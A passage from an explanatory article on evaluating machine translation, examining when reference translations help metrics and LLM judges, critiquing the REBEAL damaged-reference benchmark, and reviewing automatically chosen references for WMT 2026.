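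However, the last two rows show that the groups differ in more than their references. Command R7B gained even though it uses no references, probably because Russian, Chinese and German are much easier for a small language model than Icelandic or Estonian. A reference may also rank low because the competing systems are excellent, and excellent systems are harder to put in order. GPT-4.1's loss of 0.030 may be a rough measure of that added difficulty. If so, poor references account for a loss of about 0.12 in the overlap metrics, which is still several times what a reference added for the evaluators in the matched pairs.

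The low ranks that Kim and colleagues found for human references in the 2024 MQM data are a little unfair to the translators, because the speech transcripts were faulty. If we leave out speech and recompute the averages from Freitag and colleagues' figures for each type of text, the two English–German references rise from 6th and 9th to 2nd and 7th of 19, and the Spanish one from 8th to 4th of 15. The best systems still rank above the references.

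### References damaged on purpose

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REBEAL, tests how a wrong reference affects evaluators' scores. It has 705 English passages with German, Chinese and Korean references, which people made by correcting existing translations. For each passage, the evaluator scores the same translation twice, once with the clean reference and once with a damaged one. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the translation scores higher with the damaged reference.

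| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or deleted letters | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fragments copied from the source | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Translation into a third language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Neighbouring passage instead of the right one | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reversed meaning ("improved" becomes "did not improve") | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
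| Swapped names | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Except in the last row, these rates look reassuring, but a low violation rate isn't the same as robustness. The translation hasn't changed, so an expert who judged it against the source would give it the same score both times. MetricX-24 instead adds 8.1 penalty points on average when the reference has scrambled letters and 9.6 when it contains copied fragments. That is nearly two major errors' worth of penalty for a translation that may be perfect. REBEAL's design says that a good evaluator should ignore scrambled letters, yet its measures count a large drop in the score as a success. (The damage is also severe. Even the mildest level affects about 30% of the reference.)

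For an evaluator that takes the source as input, the size of the change is more informative than the violation rate, and a smaller change is better. The high violation rates for references in a third language are therefore a minor fault. A Chinese reference still conveys what a German translation should mean, and MetricX-24 adds only 0.8 points on average when the reference is in a third language, compared with 7.1 for the wrong passage. The metric seems to use the meaning of the foreign text, which is sensible. The same tolerance is dangerous when the *output* is in the wrong language.

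Damaged references had a smaller effect on system rankings. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems with clean and with damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. The same kind of damage throughout a test set lowers every system's score, so much of the effect cancels out when systems are compared.

### Does changing a name raise chrF by 43 points?

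Swapping the names in a reference raised chrF by 43 points on average. Kim and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't detect wrong names and even give them higher scores.

A name alone can't have this effect. If a translation has the right name, changing that name in the reference leaves the two texts with less in common. For example, when a translation matches the 13-word Bremen reference exactly, changing "Bremen" to "Bergen" in the reference reduces the matching words from 13 to 12, so the chrF score should fall slightly.

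In the published example, the English source is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours," which contains no names. The clean German reference begins *Wenn sie aufgeladen ist* ("When it is charged"). The version with a swapped name is *Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden*, roughly "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours". This would be a normal German sentence with *Voll* ("fully") in place of the surname Weber, so the software that looks for names probably mistook *Voll* for one. More importantly, the rest of the sentence is translated differently from the clean reference, so it can't be that reference with one word changed.

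The scores suggest that the two translations were not made independently. When the reference was in a third language, chrF fell by 40 points on average, so it must have averaged at least 40 with clean references. Swapping names raised it by 43 points, to at least 83. This figure is approximate because the software found names in only about half of the passages. Independent translations of a passage are rarely so similar. In the 2024 English–German data, one error-free human translation scored against another had an average chrF of about 60.

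The references with swapped names are therefore probably near-copies of the translation being scored. This would also explain why the gain shrank from 49 points to 33 as Kim and colleagues swapped more names, since each swap makes a near-copy less similar to the translation. The 43 points reflect how the benchmark was built and are not evidence that chrF rewards wrong names.

This changes the conclusion for the trained metrics, which seem to have detected many of the swapped names. A metric that ignored the names should give a translation an excellent score when the reference is a near-copy of it. Yet in about three-quarters of cases, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 gave no better score than with the clean reference, and MetricX-24 added 1.2 penalty points on average. The finding that swapped names reversed up to 8 of 36 system pairs is also unreliable, because references copied from one system's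 output would favour that system.

The effect of wrong names on scores still needs a proper test, because REBEAL's other evidence shows that wrong names occur in human references, making up 2.6–14.7% of reference errors in the three datasets that label them separately. A developer can change one name in each clean reference, confirm with a file comparison that nothing else has changed, and measure how much the scores change.

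### Natural errors and attempted repairs

Kim and colleagues also used their comparison of the two human translations in the 2024 English–German data to test how natural errors in a reference affect agreement with the MQM scores. In all 288 segments, the translation being scored had no marked errors. chrF's correlation with the MQM scores was 0.14 when the reference was also error-free and −0.16 when the reference had errors.

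These correlations cannot have been computed as described, because a translation without marked errors has an MQM score of zero, and a correlation with gold scores that are all zero is undefined. The researchers may have used some other set of gold scores, but until that is clear, the change of sign can't be used as evidence.

They then tried three ways of repairing the problem with names by combining scores from versions of an evaluator with and without a reference:

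- Averaging the two scores doesn't change the violation rate, because the reference-free score is the same for both references and cancels out.
- Taking the lower of the two scores reduced xCOMET's violation rate from 0.38 to 0.21 when few names had changed, but only by using the reference-free score for 55–80% of the segments.
- Treating a large gap between the scores as a warning of a bad reference worked well for copied fragments and wrong passages. If we pick one damaged and one clean reference at random, the damaged one has the larger gap 85–88% of the time. For swapped names and xCOMET, the figure was 52%, about the same as a coin toss.

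The failures with swapped names may come partly from the faulty construction. The success of the third method is more useful because comparing the two scores should expose files whose references have accidentally shifted by one row, which is a common mistake.

### References chosen without references

For ten of its 2026 language pairs, WMT had no references made or corrected by people. *In the Blind* produced references automatically for these and six other pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. Three reference-free evaluators scored the candidates, and a program picked one for each document. GPT-5.5 then corrected a few of the weakest choices.

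The first attempt revealed a serious weakness in the evaluators, which sometimes favoured text in the wrong language. A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the identifier had mistaken for Malay, but most of the others were real failures. Of the 198 documents chosen for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The evaluators had scored fluent Russian that conveyed the meaning of the source above correct Kazakh. Penalising candidates in the wrong language reduced the number flagged to zero, although the same identifier was used both to apply the penalty and to count the failures.

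Human scores later showed that the evaluators had also chosen poorly among usable translations. The reference was within 2 ESA points of the strongest systems where the program had kept a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 14–17 points behind them where it had preferred a smaller model specialised in translation. The two frontier models had also translated those documents, so better candidates were probably available.

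Even so, the automatic references worked well for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, the researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF with each kind of reference. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was 0.83 using the automatic references and 0.82 using the human ones. Over all 16 language pairs, τ was only 0.63 using the automatic references. Ten of those pairs have no human references, so nobody knows how they would have done there.

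The average also obscures a clear bias towards GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the references and came first by chrF but only eighth in the human evaluation. This bias makes little difference for most pairs of systems, but it makes the chrF ranking useless to someone deciding whether to buy GPT-5.5.

### How LLM judges use a reference answer

An LLM judge can rely on a reference too much or too little. In translation, the early worry was that judges relied on it too much. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges relied heavily on the reference and made limited use of the source. A judge that does this would repeat the reference's mistakes. The finding was true of the models of the time, but the best judges of 2025 ranked systems very well from the source alone, so they can evidently make good use of it.

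*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges that compared answers to questions with reference answers, and replaced some references with ones that contradicted what the model had learned in training. The judges often relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference.

Suppose a station's chatbot answers questions about departures. Trains to Bremen usually leave from platform 4, but today they leave from platform 7, so the reference answer is 7. If the judge has learned that the answer is 4, it may override the reference, accepting 4 and rejecting 7. The reference supplies information that the judge can't have, so it is useless if the judge overrides it.

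*Judging Against the Reference* treats every such departure as a failure, because the judge is instructed to follow the reference. This is reasonable when the reference covers current platforms, company rules or recent events. It is less obviously right when the reference is wrong. If a reference gives 17 × 3 as 41, most people would want the judge to object. Ideally, the judge would still base its verdict on the reference but separately warn that the reference looks wrong, so that a person can decide whether to trust it.

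Without a reference, the judge must be able to recognise a correct answer. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers against references, includes a prompt for this case, in which the judge is told to analyse a maths problem and a proposed solution, then finish with "yes" or "no". This may work well only for problems the judge can solve, and checking often matters most for the problems it can't.

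A developer could instead have the judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. This may help by making the judge work through the problem before it sees someone else's solution. But it adds no new information, and if the judge gets the problem wrong, it will probably mark the same wrong answer as correct. The GPT-5.5 results in *In the Blind* also suggest that references written by a model favour that model's answers.

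An easy way to test how a judge uses references is to have it mark one correct response to each of a hundred questions, first with the correct reference and then with a plausible wrong one. The reference has no effect if the verdicts never change. If they always change, the judge is only comparing the response with the reference, and its results will be exactly as good as the references.

### Deciding whether to use a reference

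For translation, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. **Start with how the evaluator will be used.** A filter for new translations won't have references, so validate it without them, even if the test set includes them. Otherwise the agreement will probably look slightly better than it will be in practice.
2. **Check the references.** Mix about a hundred of them with the systems' outputs and have experts judge them all against the source. If the references come out near the top, any kind of evaluator can use them. If several systems beat them, don't rely on chrF, BLEU or YiSi-1.
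3. **Find out where the references came from.** If one of the systems under comparison wrote them or supplied the drafts, get other references or score without them.
4. **Run the evaluator both ways on annotated data.** Keep the reference if it improves agreement in the languages and texts that matter. The average gains at WMT were small enough that a few hundred segments may not settle the question. In that case, use whichever version is cheaper.
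5. **Check the language of the output separately.** A language identifier costs almost nothing and catches a mistake that reference-free evaluators can miss.

If no references exist, it's rarely worth paying translators to write them just for a strong evaluator. The gain of one to three hundredths is small, and the same money could pay for human judgements of the systems. The exception is a language that the evaluator handles poorly, where a good reference may supply most of the information needed to judge a translation.

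Validating evaluators is also hardest in such languages. Garland and Berger, who don't speak Northern Sámi, made their own test data by damaging 1,000 of 2,000 segments with punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and pieces of the source text. They acknowledge that this falls far short of a real test set. The data can show whether an evaluator detects crude damage, but not whether it would detect a fluent mistranslation, so there is no good substitute for finding a speaker when the decision matters.

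Reporting scores both with and without references makes most sense when the references are of uneven quality, or when the result will decide between different developers' systems. If both scores favour the same system, the choice of reference probably didn't decide the result, although both scores could share a bias. If they disagree, the developer should correct any faulty references behind the difference and then have people compare the two systems directly.

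Outside translation, whether an LLM judge needs a reference depends mainly on whether it could produce the correct answer without one. If it couldn't, it needs a reference and a clear instruction to treat that reference as correct. For tasks the judge could solve itself, such as most school mathematics, it's worth running it with and without the reference and having a person check the cases where the verdict changes, because some will be the judge's mistakes and others will be errors in the answer key.
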